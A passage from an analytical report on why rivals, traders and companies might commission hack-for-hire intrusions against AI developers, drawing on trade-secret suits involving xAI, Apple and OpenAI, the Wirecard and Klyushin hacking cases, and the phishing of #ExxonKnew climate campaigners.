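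xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited eight of its engineers and executives that summer to get at its secrets. Besides Li, it accused Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer, of copying source code to a personal device, and a senior finance executive of taking plans for expanding its data centres. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted any files before joining and that Li had never started work there, because it withdrew his offer. In OpenAI's motion to dismiss, summarised by its lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the company argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secret.

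Lin agreed and dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". The restraining order against Li had weakened the larger case because it kept him from working at OpenAI, so xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his files.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend the complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused on 9 March because xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI then had eight days to find out, without discovery, what had happened inside OpenAI. Tishler suggested that a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential files would have been enough to connect OpenAI to the alleged theft. A plaintiff in that position could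 gain a lot from one such message, although nobody has accused xAI of trying to get one unlawfully.

xAI's revised complaint relied partly on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed its secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to take them. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time she did not allow xAI to amend. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

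### Apple's suit against OpenAI and newer cases

Apple has got much further than xAI. It sued OpenAI in July 2026 (Tilo, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). The other defendants are Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, who spent 24 years at Apple; Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer; and io Products, the device start-up OpenAI bought in 2025. Apple alleges that they extracted information about product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees to help OpenAI build devices. The defendants deny this. OpenAI says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft in order to stop people from leaving.

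On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some documents early. He called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). At a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). The judge can enforce the agreement, which Apple describes as an order to stop. Davila was more doubtful about inspecting every device and storage system that might hold Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask".

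OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November in a filing covered by CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. It accuses Apple of encouraging staff to keep work files in personal iCloud and iMessage accounts, then making them leave on the day they announce a move to a competitor, before they can separate their work files from their personal ones. Apple replies that it gives staff a separate work account and does not pursue people who keep files by accident, according to WSVN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*.

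OpenAI also has a trade-secret claim, which alleges that a man who left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence that it holds OpenAI's information and denies using the employee to get it. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* reports that the trial of Apple's claims is due to start on 19 July 2027.

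Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that OpenAI, Tan and Liu say Apple's lawsuit depends on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple. OpenAI also alleges that Apple still has access to former employees' personal devices and accounts. Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its case. The alleged monitoring is close to hired intrusion, but it concerns Apple's own conduct and involves no outside hackers, and no court has ruled on it. If OpenAI is right about the messages, they may help to explain why Apple won early concessions while xAI, which had no such material from inside OpenAI, never reached discovery.

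A company can also learn about a rival's conduct when someone there volunteers the information. Runlayer (2026), whose software manages AI agents for businesses, sued Rippling on 28 July over confidential information Runlayer had shared during a product trial. It says a Rippling insider texted its chief executive that a project was under way to build "essentially a clone" of its product. Runlayer asked for a preliminary injunction and early discovery. Runlayer's account suggests that a plaintiff with a willing source inside the rival has little reason to hire a hacker.

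### The Linwei Ding prosecution

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with four counts of stealing trade secrets about the data centres that Google uses to train and run large AI models. The alleged theft required no outside intruder. According to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Ding copied material from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and Google's software for detecting data theft did not detect this. He allegedly uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023.

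He also allegedly let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, to make it seem he was at work. According to prosecutors, a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company there. Like the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, he already had permission to be inside. The alleged theft lasted almost a year and produced detailed technical files, whereas hired hackers usually steal email. A rival that wanted a developer's technology would probably get more from an insider than from a phishing campaign.

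### What hiring cannot supply

A rival can usually get a great deal of knowledge by hiring the person who has it. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it. They are not allowed to disclose Apple's secrets, but they bring their general skills and their sense of which approaches work, which the law does not treat as trade secrets. Lin's rulings also leave recruiters in California free to ask about past work. OpenAI's lawyers told her that the company "does not need or want anyone's trade secrets". Any defendant would say this, but it is plausible for a company that can hire so many of its competitors' staff. Ordinary competition for technical knowledge is therefore a weak motive for hacking.

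Proof for a lawsuit is the clearest exception, because the people who know whether a rival used a stolen file usually work for that rival, and hiring them away would take months and might not produce a witness. The company that lost an employee is therefore more likely to want an intrusion than the company that hired them. ViSalus was in that position, and xAI and Apple are in a similar one now.

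A departing employee knows a developer's release plans only up to the last day of work, and the developer can change a launch date the following week. A competitor that learned the new date through a hired intrusion could bring its own announcement forward. But the date would be useful only until the product appeared, and the competitor would have to act on it without revealing that it knew.

Knowing a rival's pay offer can be worth more than it seems. For example, a company ready to bid $15 million for an engineer could bid $10.5 million instead if it learned that a rival had offered $10 million. It would save $4.5 million, far more than the price of a hacked mailbox. The offer may well be in the engineer's personal email, which neither company protects. However, candidates often tell one bidder what another has offered, so the stolen email might only show whether the engineer was exaggerating.

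A new employee also cannot reproduce a current code base from memory. xAI, as plaintiff, argues that the files Li allegedly took could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. But the competitor would have to hide its use of the code from its own engineers, any of whom might later testify. A court could also forbid the company to use anything built on the code, which might delay a product worth far more than the savings.

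A departing employee's personal accounts may be the weakest point for all four kinds of information. If xAI's allegations are true, a copy of its code was in an engineer's private storage for at least 17 days before the company noticed. During that time, an intruder could have tried to get the code by phishing that one engineer instead of attacking xAI's systems.

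## Investors, short sellers and traders

A listed company can profit from reading its critics' emails before the critics publish, and traders can make money by seeing a company's announcements early. People have broken into computers for both reasons in other industries. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes both motives more relevant to AI developers.

### The people who doubted Wirecard

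Matthew Earl, a short seller in London, became interested in the German payments company Wirecard in 2015, when it agreed to pay about €340 million for an Indian business that he thought was worth much less. He said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that it looked like "a classic accounting fraud". Earl bet against the shares and in February 2016 published a report under the name Zatarra Research, accusing Wirecard of deceiving shareholders and having links to money laundering. Wirecard called the claims baseless.

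Somebody soon worked out who had written the report. In December 2016 a document appeared online accusing Earl of insider trading and market manipulation, with photographs of him at his front door taken that summer. Cars followed him, and he arranged a password with his children's school so that strangers could not collect them. Two men from the investigations firm Kroll came to his house and handed him a letter from Jones Day, Wirecard's law firm, accusing him of conspiracy and defamation. Kroll and Jones Day deny misconduct, according to Global Data Review. *Jones Day Denies Harassing Wirecard Critic With Probe* (Osborne-Crowley, 2023) reports that Jones Day and a private investigation business called their inquiries reasonable in the circumstances.

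Earl also received more than 3,000 suspicious emails over about three years. Some seemed to come from his sister, and others linked to news about Wirecard. He believes he never clicked on a malicious link. He sent the emails to Citizen Lab, which was already investigating similar messages to a journalist. Citizen Lab traced the emails to Dark Basin, an operation it links to BellTroX. It found that the targets in this group either held short positions in Wirecard around that time or were reporters covering the company. The hackers wrote to some of them almost daily for months. Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, the Financial Times reporters who investigated Wirecard's accounts, describe hacking, eavesdropping and physical surveillance in a *Q&A* with the Committee to Protect Journalists.

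The list of hacking targets that Reuters obtained shows that BellTroX heavily targeted short sellers, reporters and financial analysts who had doubted Wirecard. Several of the hacking attempts coincided with legal threats from the company. The timing suggests that whoever paid the hackers was following the dispute between Wirecard and its critics, but it does not identify the client, because anyone with a large stake in the share price had a reason to follow that dispute.

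A company in Wirecard's position could use its critics' emails to learn when they planned to publish and who inside the company was talking to them, and also to discredit them. Private messages from journalists, short sellers and hedge funds appeared on a website called Zatarra Leaks, and the targets say the messages were misleadingly edited. Citizen Lab suspects that a separate group compiled the material, because the writing was sophisticated and included investigators' jargon and detailed organisation charts. Emails between a reporter and a short seller can make ordinary research look like a plot to push down the share price. German authorities investigated Earl over alleged market manipulation, but AFP's *Surveillance, hacking* attributes that investigation to his report, not to the leak.

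### Who ordered the Wirecard hacking

The best evidence about the client comes from the New York case against the investigator Aviram Azari. Prosecutors said Wirecard used his firm to gather intelligence on people and financial firms that had criticised it, according to *Private eye whose hacking of hedge funds and journalists left victims* (Dolmetsch, 2023). Azari's lawyer, Barry Zone, also said the charges related to work for Wirecard. Zone described Azari as a middleman who was not cooperating with prosecutors, according to Silicon UK's *Israeli Private Eye Pleads Guilty In Wirecard Hacking Case*.

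Prosecutors and the defence therefore agree that the company was Wirecard. The public record does not establish who there hired Azari, or whether that person knew the work involved hacking. Common Dreams reported that Azari told the judge at his sentencing, "You don't know everything. There will come a day". Lawyers for Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, declined to comment to Reuters about the company's relationship with Azari or BellTroX.

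On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from accounts in Asia, and collapsed a week later. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 on charges that include fraud and market manipulation. He says he is innocent and blames a group around Jan Marsalek, a former board member who disappeared in 2020. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that the disputed business had existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The court plans to rule on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). The charges concern Wirecard's accounts, so the verdict is unlikely to settle who commissioned the hacking.

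Wirecard survived for more than four years after Earl's report. If the people who hired Azari knew that its profits were false, the risk of being exposed as his clients would have done little to deter them.

### How an early document becomes a trading profit

A share price reflects what investors expect, and it usually moves when a company announces something different. Someone who reads the announcement early can trade before the price moves.

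A trader might learn from a stolen draft of a company's results that it earned $0.80 per share, when analysts expect $1. The trader sells the shares short by borrowing 100,000 and selling them at $50 each, for $5 million. When the company publishes its results, the price falls 8 per cent, to $46. The trader buys 100,000 shares for $4.6 million, returns them to the lender and keeps $400,000, less fees. The trader could make the same profit without borrowing shares by using a contract for difference, under which a broker and a customer settle the change in a share's price in cash. If the broker asked for a deposit of 20 per cent of the $5 million, the trader would need only $1 million.

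The price does not always react as the trader expects. If it moved 8 per cent the right way 70 per cent of the time and 8 per cent the wrong way otherwise, the average gain would be 3.2 per cent, or $160,000 on a $5 million position. That is still eight times the $20,000 that BellTroX charged for its most expensive mailboxes.

Vladislav Klyushin, who owned the Moscow technology company M-13, traded on stolen earnings information from about January 2018 to September 2020. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, he and, allegedly, four other Russians broke into two filing agents, which submit listed companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They used employees' stolen login details to read the unpublished results of hundreds of companies, including Tesla and Snap. They made close to $100 million from about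 $9 million invested in trades around earnings announcements, but lost nearly $10 million on their other trades.

The trading records were strong evidence against Klyushin. His group traded around more than 2,000 earnings announcements, and the two hacked agents had filed over 97 per cent of them. A witness put the odds of this pattern arising without a connection to the agents at less than one in a trillion. A jury convicted Klyushin in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $34 million. His lawyers argued there was no evidence he had inside information or knew of any hacking, according to BusinessLive's *US jails Russian businessman for nine years for hack-and-trade scheme* (2023).

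These hackers traded for themselves on what they stole, and nobody hired them. Klyushin also invested other people's money and took up to 60 per cent of the profits.

In an earlier case, traders allegedly did pay the hackers. The SEC (2015) accused two Ukrainians of breaking into newswires, which distribute companies' press releases, and 30 other defendants of trading on the stolen releases. Prosecutors said the traders gave the hackers "shopping lists" of the releases they wanted (The Moscow Times, 2015). The traders paid a flat rate or a percentage of their profits, according to the indictments described by the Los Angeles Times (2015). Some gave the hackers access to their brokerage accounts so the hackers could check that they were getting their full share.

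On 1 May 2013 a newswire held one company's profit warning for 36 minutes before releasing it. Traders allegedly began selling the company's shares short ten minutes after the newswire received the warning, and made $511,000 when the price fell. One of the accused hackers, Oleksandr Ieremenko, then hacked the SEC's own filing system, according to a later SEC complaint. Traders allegedly used the files he took to trade before at least 157 earnings releases in 2016, making at least $4.1 million.

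In all three schemes the hackers targeted an organisation that held many companies' announcements. An AI developer's banks, auditors and publicity agencies are similar targets. But trading leaves records that reading a lawyer's email does not. Brokers know who holds each account, and regulators can compare the time of a trade with the time of an intrusion. Klyushin's group repeated its method so often that the pattern was obvious, but someone who traded only once on a single stolen document would be much harder to catch.

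### Listings and valuations

Anthropic and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, sold shares to the public in 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not decided when to go ahead (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026).

| Company | Status | Money raised in its latest large share sale | Valuation at that sale |
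|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November 2026 | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private placement | About $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares |
| SpaceX | Listed in June 2026 | $85.7 billion | About $1.77 trillion |
| OpenAI | Private | $122 billion | $852 billion |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta were already listed, but they earn money from many other businesses. Anthropic depends on AI alone, so news about its models or customers should affect its share price more.

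Investors do not yet agree on what Anthropic is worth. It sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Early analysts' estimates ranged from a fair value of $92 to a two-year target of $155. A trader could also hide easily among the many buyers and sellers. A $10 million position at $97 is about 103,000 shares, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the 980 million that Anthropic sold. If the price moved 5 per cent in the trader's favour, the trader would make $500,000.

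News about AI developers also moves the shares of the companies that finance and supply them. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC took part in its private placement, so companies that sell it chips or computing power now also own part of it. Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a repost of a CBS News story, reports that AI-related shares had swung sharply in the preceding weeks, partly because investors worried about companies' borrowing to build data centres.

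### Documents that would move a price

Anthropic's unpublished results are the clearest example of information that traders might want, but they would not always be easy to trade on. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 47 per cent from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Someone who had seen those figures early would still have had to guess whether investors would care more about the growth or the loss.

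A decision to cancel a large computing order would be easier to interpret, since it would be bad news for the supplier. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*. A trader who learned that OpenAI was about to cut that plan could short the shares of chipmakers and data-centre companies that depend on that spending. Evidence that Amazon or Google was preparing to sell much of its Anthropic stake would be similarly valuable, as would early news of a serious security breach, a government investigation or a failed training run.

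Legal documents can also be valuable to traders who have no part in the dispute. Musk's lawsuit threatened to remove OpenAI's leaders shortly before a possible listing. A trader who knew that a listed developer was about to settle a case for far less than investors feared could buy its shares before the announcement.

Prediction markets let people bet on smaller pieces of news by buying contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Some contracts cover when a model will be released or which company's model will lead a ranking. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model comes out by the end of the month sells for 25 cents. A trader who knows the model will be released in time buys 40,000 contracts, and the purchases raise the average price to 40 cents. The trader pays $16,000 and receives $40,000, a profit of $24,000. If the trader learned the date by paying $20,000 for a break-in to a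 mailbox, only $4,000 would be left.

Stealing a launch date to bet on it would be worthwhile only in a prediction market big enough to absorb large bets. Employees who know the date don't need to steal it, so a developer has more reason to worry about its own staff betting on a launch than about hired hackers. The developer can forbid such bets, but staff may ask a friend to place them.

### Where the comparison with Wirecard fails

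Private companies have few short sellers because their shares do not trade on an exchange and few can be borrowed. People who doubt OpenAI can instead bet against its listed suppliers and lenders. One of those companies might therefore have as much reason as OpenAI to want to know what a critic of OpenAI is about to publish.

A listing would expose OpenAI to short sellers directly, as it has Anthropic. Short selling of Anthropic may be limited at first, because most of its existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, which leaves fewer shares to trade and borrow until about mid-May 2027. Short sellers will still have reason to be interested. According to the CBS story, a study of 32 of the biggest listings found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

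Trading in private companies also offers opportunities, though smaller ones. Investors can buy existing shares on secondary markets such as Forge Global, which recorded OpenAI at a valuation of around $880 billion in April 2026, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. Buyers there see much less financial information than buyers of listed shares, so a stolen set of accounts would tell them more. They could also target the company's existing investors, who often receive confidential figures. The wider hacking campaign in the Azari case targeted hedge funds including Coatue Management and Blue Ridge Capital. The hacking attempts on WeWork's executives, which began as SoftBank prepared to invest, show that a private company can attract hackers around a funding round.

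More importantly, Wirecard's critics were trying to expose something hidden, while much of the case against AI developers rests on published numbers. Anthropic's filing shows $895.4 billion of commitments against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. A short seller who thinks Anthropic cannot afford this can say so without a secret source, and the company would learn little from the short seller's emails except when the report was coming out. The motive for hacking would be stronger if the critic had a source inside the company, or if the company had misled investors.

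A healthy company also has more to lose from being exposed as a client of hackers than a company hiding a fraud does. If such exposure cut Anthropic's value by 5 per cent, its shareholders would lose about $75 billion at the offer price. A critic's report could cause a similar fall, but the company can answer it publicly.

Investors trying to replace a company's directors could use the board's private messages to win over other shareholders. At Anthropic, stolen messages would not help a hostile investor win a shareholder vote. The seven co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either.

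### Why leaks are cheaper

Staff, bankers and investors already reveal a lot about AI developers. OpenAI announced its confidential filing to go public because "We expect it to leak", according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. By then the press had reported its annualised revenue and its failure to meet some internal targets for revenue and user growth. A short seller or journalist can often get such information by talking to people, which costs less than an intrusion and is usually legal for the person asking.

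Published leaks are less useful to traders because everyone else can trade on them as soon as they appear. A trader needs the information earlier, and the cheapest source is usually an insider willing to pass on a tip. But trading on such a tip is normally illegal, and the insider can identify the trader and testify. A hacker who sells documents through an intermediary may never learn the trader's name, so a trader without a trusted insider has a reason to pay for theft.

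## Activist campaigns

Campaigners against AI developers want new laws, limits on how the companies are run or a halt to development. A company's internal documents could help them argue for any of these, which is a motive for intrusion, though the reward would be influence rather than money. In the best-documented case of hacking around a public campaign, however, the campaigners were the victims, and the US government alleges that a firm working for the company they were criticising ordered the attack.

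### The meeting of Exxon's critics

In 2015 journalists reported that ExxonMobil's own scientists had warned its executives about climate change decades earlier. Campaigners using the hashtag #ExxonKnew argued that the company had deceived the public. In January 2016 Kenny Bruno, an environmental advocate, emailed the agenda for a private strategy meeting to a group of activists, who met at the Manhattan office of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a philanthropy that supports climate work. According to NPR's *The U.S. is trying to unravel a hacking plot* (2025), the email mentioned convincing the public that Exxon was a "corrupt institution" and possible legal action by state attorneys general and the Justice Department.

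Kert Davies, who founded a group that monitors the fossil fuel industry, was at the meeting. He told Grist that about a month later he received an email that seemed to come from Facebook and read "Kert, you have 5 poke." He then got others that looked like notices from Twitter and LinkedIn, and he clicked on some of the links. In early March he asked fellow activists on a mailing list whether they had also received odd emails. They had, and some had typed in their passwords.

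On 13 April the Wall Street Journal quoted Bruno's email, and a day later the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published a photograph of it. State attorneys general were investigating ExxonMobil at the time. The company and some Republican lawmakers cited the email as evidence that activists and prosecutors had colluded. Prosecutors in the hack-for-hire case later wrote that the articles "appeared designed to undermine the integrity" of the state investigations or of the campaigners involved, according to The Record's *Israeli private eye gets 80-month sentence for global hack-for-hire scheme*.

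A second document took much longer to appear. NPR's *Climate activists were hacked* (2025) describes an affidavit in which a US prosecutor says that a Washington lobbying firm had an environmental lawyer's private memo as early as March 2016 and gave the oil company a copy around that time. A news outlet published a version in 2017, and the prosecutor alleges that an executive at the firm emailed the article to colleagues that day under the subject line "BOOM". If the affidavit is right, whoever held the memo waited for a useful moment to release it, so a phishing victim cannot conclude that the hackers took nothing because several months have passed without a leak.

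It is not known how much the leaks helped ExxonMobil. They did not stop the litigation. Dozens of states and localities have sued oil companies over climate change, and Grist reports that the damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. ExxonMobil won the New York attorney general's case in 2019 because the judge found that the state had not proved its claims, and no public evidence links that result to the stolen documents.

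### How Citizen Lab found the targets

In 2017, a journalist asked Citizen Lab to look at some phishing emails. Its researchers used the hackers' shortened links to find thousands of other targets, including a large cluster of people in American environmental groups. When the researchers contacted these groups that autumn, they found that all of them were connected to the #ExxonKnew campaign.

Citizen Lab gave the campaigners search terms to find old phishing emails in their own inboxes. Davies alone had received more than 80. One was made to look like a colleague sharing a file called "ExxonMobil (confidential).docx". Other campaigners had received fake Google News alerts about the company.

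The researchers compared the dates of the emails with events in the campaign and found no phishing between March 2016, when a reporter asked people about the January meeting, and June 2017, when the New York attorney general accused ExxonMobil in a court filing of potentially misleading statements. The emails increased again shortly before New York City sued the company in January 2018. This suggests that the client was following the legal threat. But the sample is incomplete, because people delete emails and the search terms could find only the kinds of messages the researchers already recognised, so the 15-month gap may be partly an effect of the method.

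All but two of the people who received Bruno's email were on the hackers' target list. The hackers also reused a stolen internal email as bait, which shows they got into at least one account. Neither finding shows which mailbox the agenda came from. According to the affidavit, the lobbying firm gave the oil company copies around February 2016. Davies received his first strange email at about that time, so the source was probably someone else. NPR found no evidence of how the firm allegedly got the copies.

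Citizen Lab said in 2020 that it lacked strong evidence of who had commissioned the phishing, and it named no client. It shared material with the US Justice Department at the request of several targets. The allegations about the client come from the department's prosecutors.

### The charges against Amit Forlit

Forlit is an Israeli private investigator who says he once served in Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency. He has described his clients as law firms, lobbyists and hedge funds. British police arrested him at Heathrow airport in 2024, and the United States asked for his extradition.

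According to the affidavit, an executive of the lobbying firm approached Forlit in 2015 about targeting climate advocates, and the firm identified people it wanted to discredit on the oil company's behalf. The investigator Aviram Azari then received a list of at least 128 targets and hired hackers in India. Forlit and Azari both called the project "Fox Hunt". The firm allegedly gave the oil company documents "likely obtained through the successful hacking". The US government's lawyer in London described the evidence that Forlit gave Azari the list as a "strong circumstantial case", so prosecutors may lack a message or witness that proves it directly.

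The indictment describes an oil company based in Irving, Texas, where ExxonMobil had its headquarters until 2023, and a public affairs firm in Washington, but names neither. One passage of the affidavit mentions emails between employees of "DCI Group", which lobbied for ExxonMobil for about a decade. NPR could not confirm that every reference to the lobbying firm is to DCI, although the affidavit cites only one such firm.

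Forlit's own lawyer, Rachel Scott, was the first to publicly name DCI Group and ExxonMobil. Satter and Tobin reported for Reuters in January 2025 that, according to her court filing, the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group". Scott was describing the accusation, although some later reports say that Forlit's lawyers admitted he had hacked for Exxon. She argued that the prosecution was a politically motivated attempt to pursue ExxonMobil.

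District Judge John McGarva rejected that argument in April 2025. *Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire Loses Extradition Fight In London Court* (John, 2025) reported that McGarva cited evidence of a meeting between Forlit and the Washington firm on 3 November 2015, emails between them, and payments to Forlit. But an extradition judge does not decide guilt, and a firm might meet and pay an investigator for lawful work. Prosecutors say the firm paid Forlit $16 million between 2013 and 2018, more than three times what Azari received from all his clients in almost five years. Since Forlit's work for the firm began two years before the climate project, the total probably includes other jobs.

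Azari pleaded guilty in his own case. Forlit, ExxonMobil and DCI all deny involvement in hacking:

- Forlit has pleaded not guilty. In an earlier sworn statement he said he had "never commissioned hacking and never paid for hacking."
- ExxonMobil says that it has not been involved in any hacking and knows of none, and that it condemns any that took place.
- DCI calls the allegations "false and unsubstantiated". Craig Stevens, a partner, told Grist that the government had told DCI that neither the firm nor its staff are under investigation. He had earlier told NPR that the government had not questioned anyone there about the hacking.

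Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that the government investigated DCI. That does not contradict Stevens, because investigators may have looked into the firm and then stopped. NPR found no sign that the Justice Department had investigated ExxonMobil in this case. At Azari's sentencing, prosecutors said ExxonMobil had used news stories based on the stolen documents, but they did not accuse the company or DCI of wrongdoing.

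Forlit appeared in a New York court in April 2026 and, as Clark reported, was released on a $1 million bond. Inner City Press' *On Hacker Amit Forlit Linked to Exxon US Gets Discovery Extension* (2026) reported that the judge, Jesse Furman, had given prosecutors until 17 June to hand over 1.5 million documents. One prosecutor mentioned "individuals above Mr. Forlit" but would not comment when Furman asked whether there would be more defendants. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so it may be too late to charge anyone new over leaks in 2016 and 2017 unless an exception applies or a sealed indictment already exists.

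In mid-October Forlit was still awaiting trial in the New York area, wearing an ankle monitor, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. No trial date appears to be public. A trial could be the first time evidence of who ordered the hacking is tested in court, though a guilty plea would probably reveal less.

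Azari is the only person known to have gone to prison over the climate hacking. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of US lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary to put BellTroX and two other Indian companies on a sanctions list, according to Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026). In the letter, published by Senator Wyden's office, the lawmakers wrote that the hackers "continue to operate with impunity."

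### A consultant with clients on both sides

The hackers knew so much about the campaigners that Citizen Lab suspected somebody had briefed them. NPR looked for a possible source and found in tax filings that DCI and Bruno were both working with the same nonprofit, New Venture Fund, when Bruno sent the agenda. New Venture Fund provides legal, accounting and administrative support to many separate projects. Bruno's project opposed oil production from Canadian tar sands, and DCI's promoted education standards among Republicans.

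The link may be a coincidence. Bruno says he had no contact with DCI and did not know it was a consultant to the fund. Lee Bodner, the fund's president, says DCI had no access to its computer systems, which did not hold that kind of sensitive message. NPR found no evidence that DCI learned anything confidential about the campaigners through the fund.

The arrangement still shows how hard it is for a small group to know who is connected to it. An AI nonprofit that shares an office, an administrator or a consultant with other projects may not know who else pays the people it works with. The other client could be an AI developer, a chip supplier, an investor or a trade association with money at stake in the same law.

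### Why campaigners seldom hire hackers

Few campaign groups could afford what prosecutors describe in the Forlit case. Encode, a nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law, had three full-time employees in 2025. If each cost $100,000 a year, hacking a single mailbox at BellTroX's top price of $20,000 would cost almost 7 per cent of the payroll. The group would get no money back, and could lose its donors and credibility if anyone found out.

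Campaigners also have cheaper sources of information than hired intruders. Former employees talk to them, and the Musk and New York Times lawsuits have made thousands of pages of internal documents public. A wealthy donor with a private grievance against a developer is a more plausible client than the group they fund, because the donor has the money and might hide the hiring from the group.

A company has far more money at stake. Suppose claimants want $100 billion from it. Leaving aside the risk of exposure, paying $16 million for information about its critics would be worthwhile if that lowered its chance of losing by 0.016 percentage points. The company could also lose a very large amount if someone traced the hacking back to it, so most companies have good reason not to try. But a public affairs firm under pressure to produce results bears only part of that loss, as do the private investigators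 it hires.

The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, is a close precedent for disputes over AI regulation. Citizen Lab found that in July and August 2017 the same hackers targeted two American groups, Fight for the Future and Free Press, that were urging the Federal Communications Commission to keep its net neutrality rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an account of the phishing that year. The dispute concerned a regulator's decision about technology, not a lawsuit. No one has publicly identified the hackers' client.

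No similar attack on a group that campaigns about AI appears to have become public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that such groups are safe. Many of the climate campaigners had noticed strange emails but did not know they were part of one organised operation until Citizen Lab contacted them more than a year later.

### Hacktivists

Hacktivists break into computers for a political cause. They choose their own targets and do the work themselves, so there is no client, intermediary or fee. In 2015, a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published a large collection of its internal emails and files. A hacktivist who objected to AI could do the same to a developer.

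Hacktivists usually want publicity, so their victims tend to learn of an attack quickly, unlike the victims of hired hackers. Hacktivists can also attack whichever system is easiest to enter, while a hired hacker usually has a list of particular people to target. A developer therefore protects itself against hacktivists mainly by securing its own servers, and against hired hackers by also protecting the accounts of executives, lawyers and directors.

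A hired intrusion and an activist leak can look the same once documents appear online. A client could have stolen files published on an anonymous website and let people blame an activist. Citizen Lab concluded that the phishing of climate campaigners was probably hired work because the same hackers had pursued hedge funds, lawyers and politicians who had nothing to do with oil. A victim who sees only the leak has no such evidence, so a developer should be slow to blame its critics.

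### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has sought information about its critics openly, through the courts. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the subpoenas overly broad and said they looked like intimidation.

Encode was one of them, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin received a subpoena too. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, in posts reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, said he would happily have told the company that Musk was not funding him. In a post quoted by Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), he said OpenAI had instead in effect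 demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public that his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

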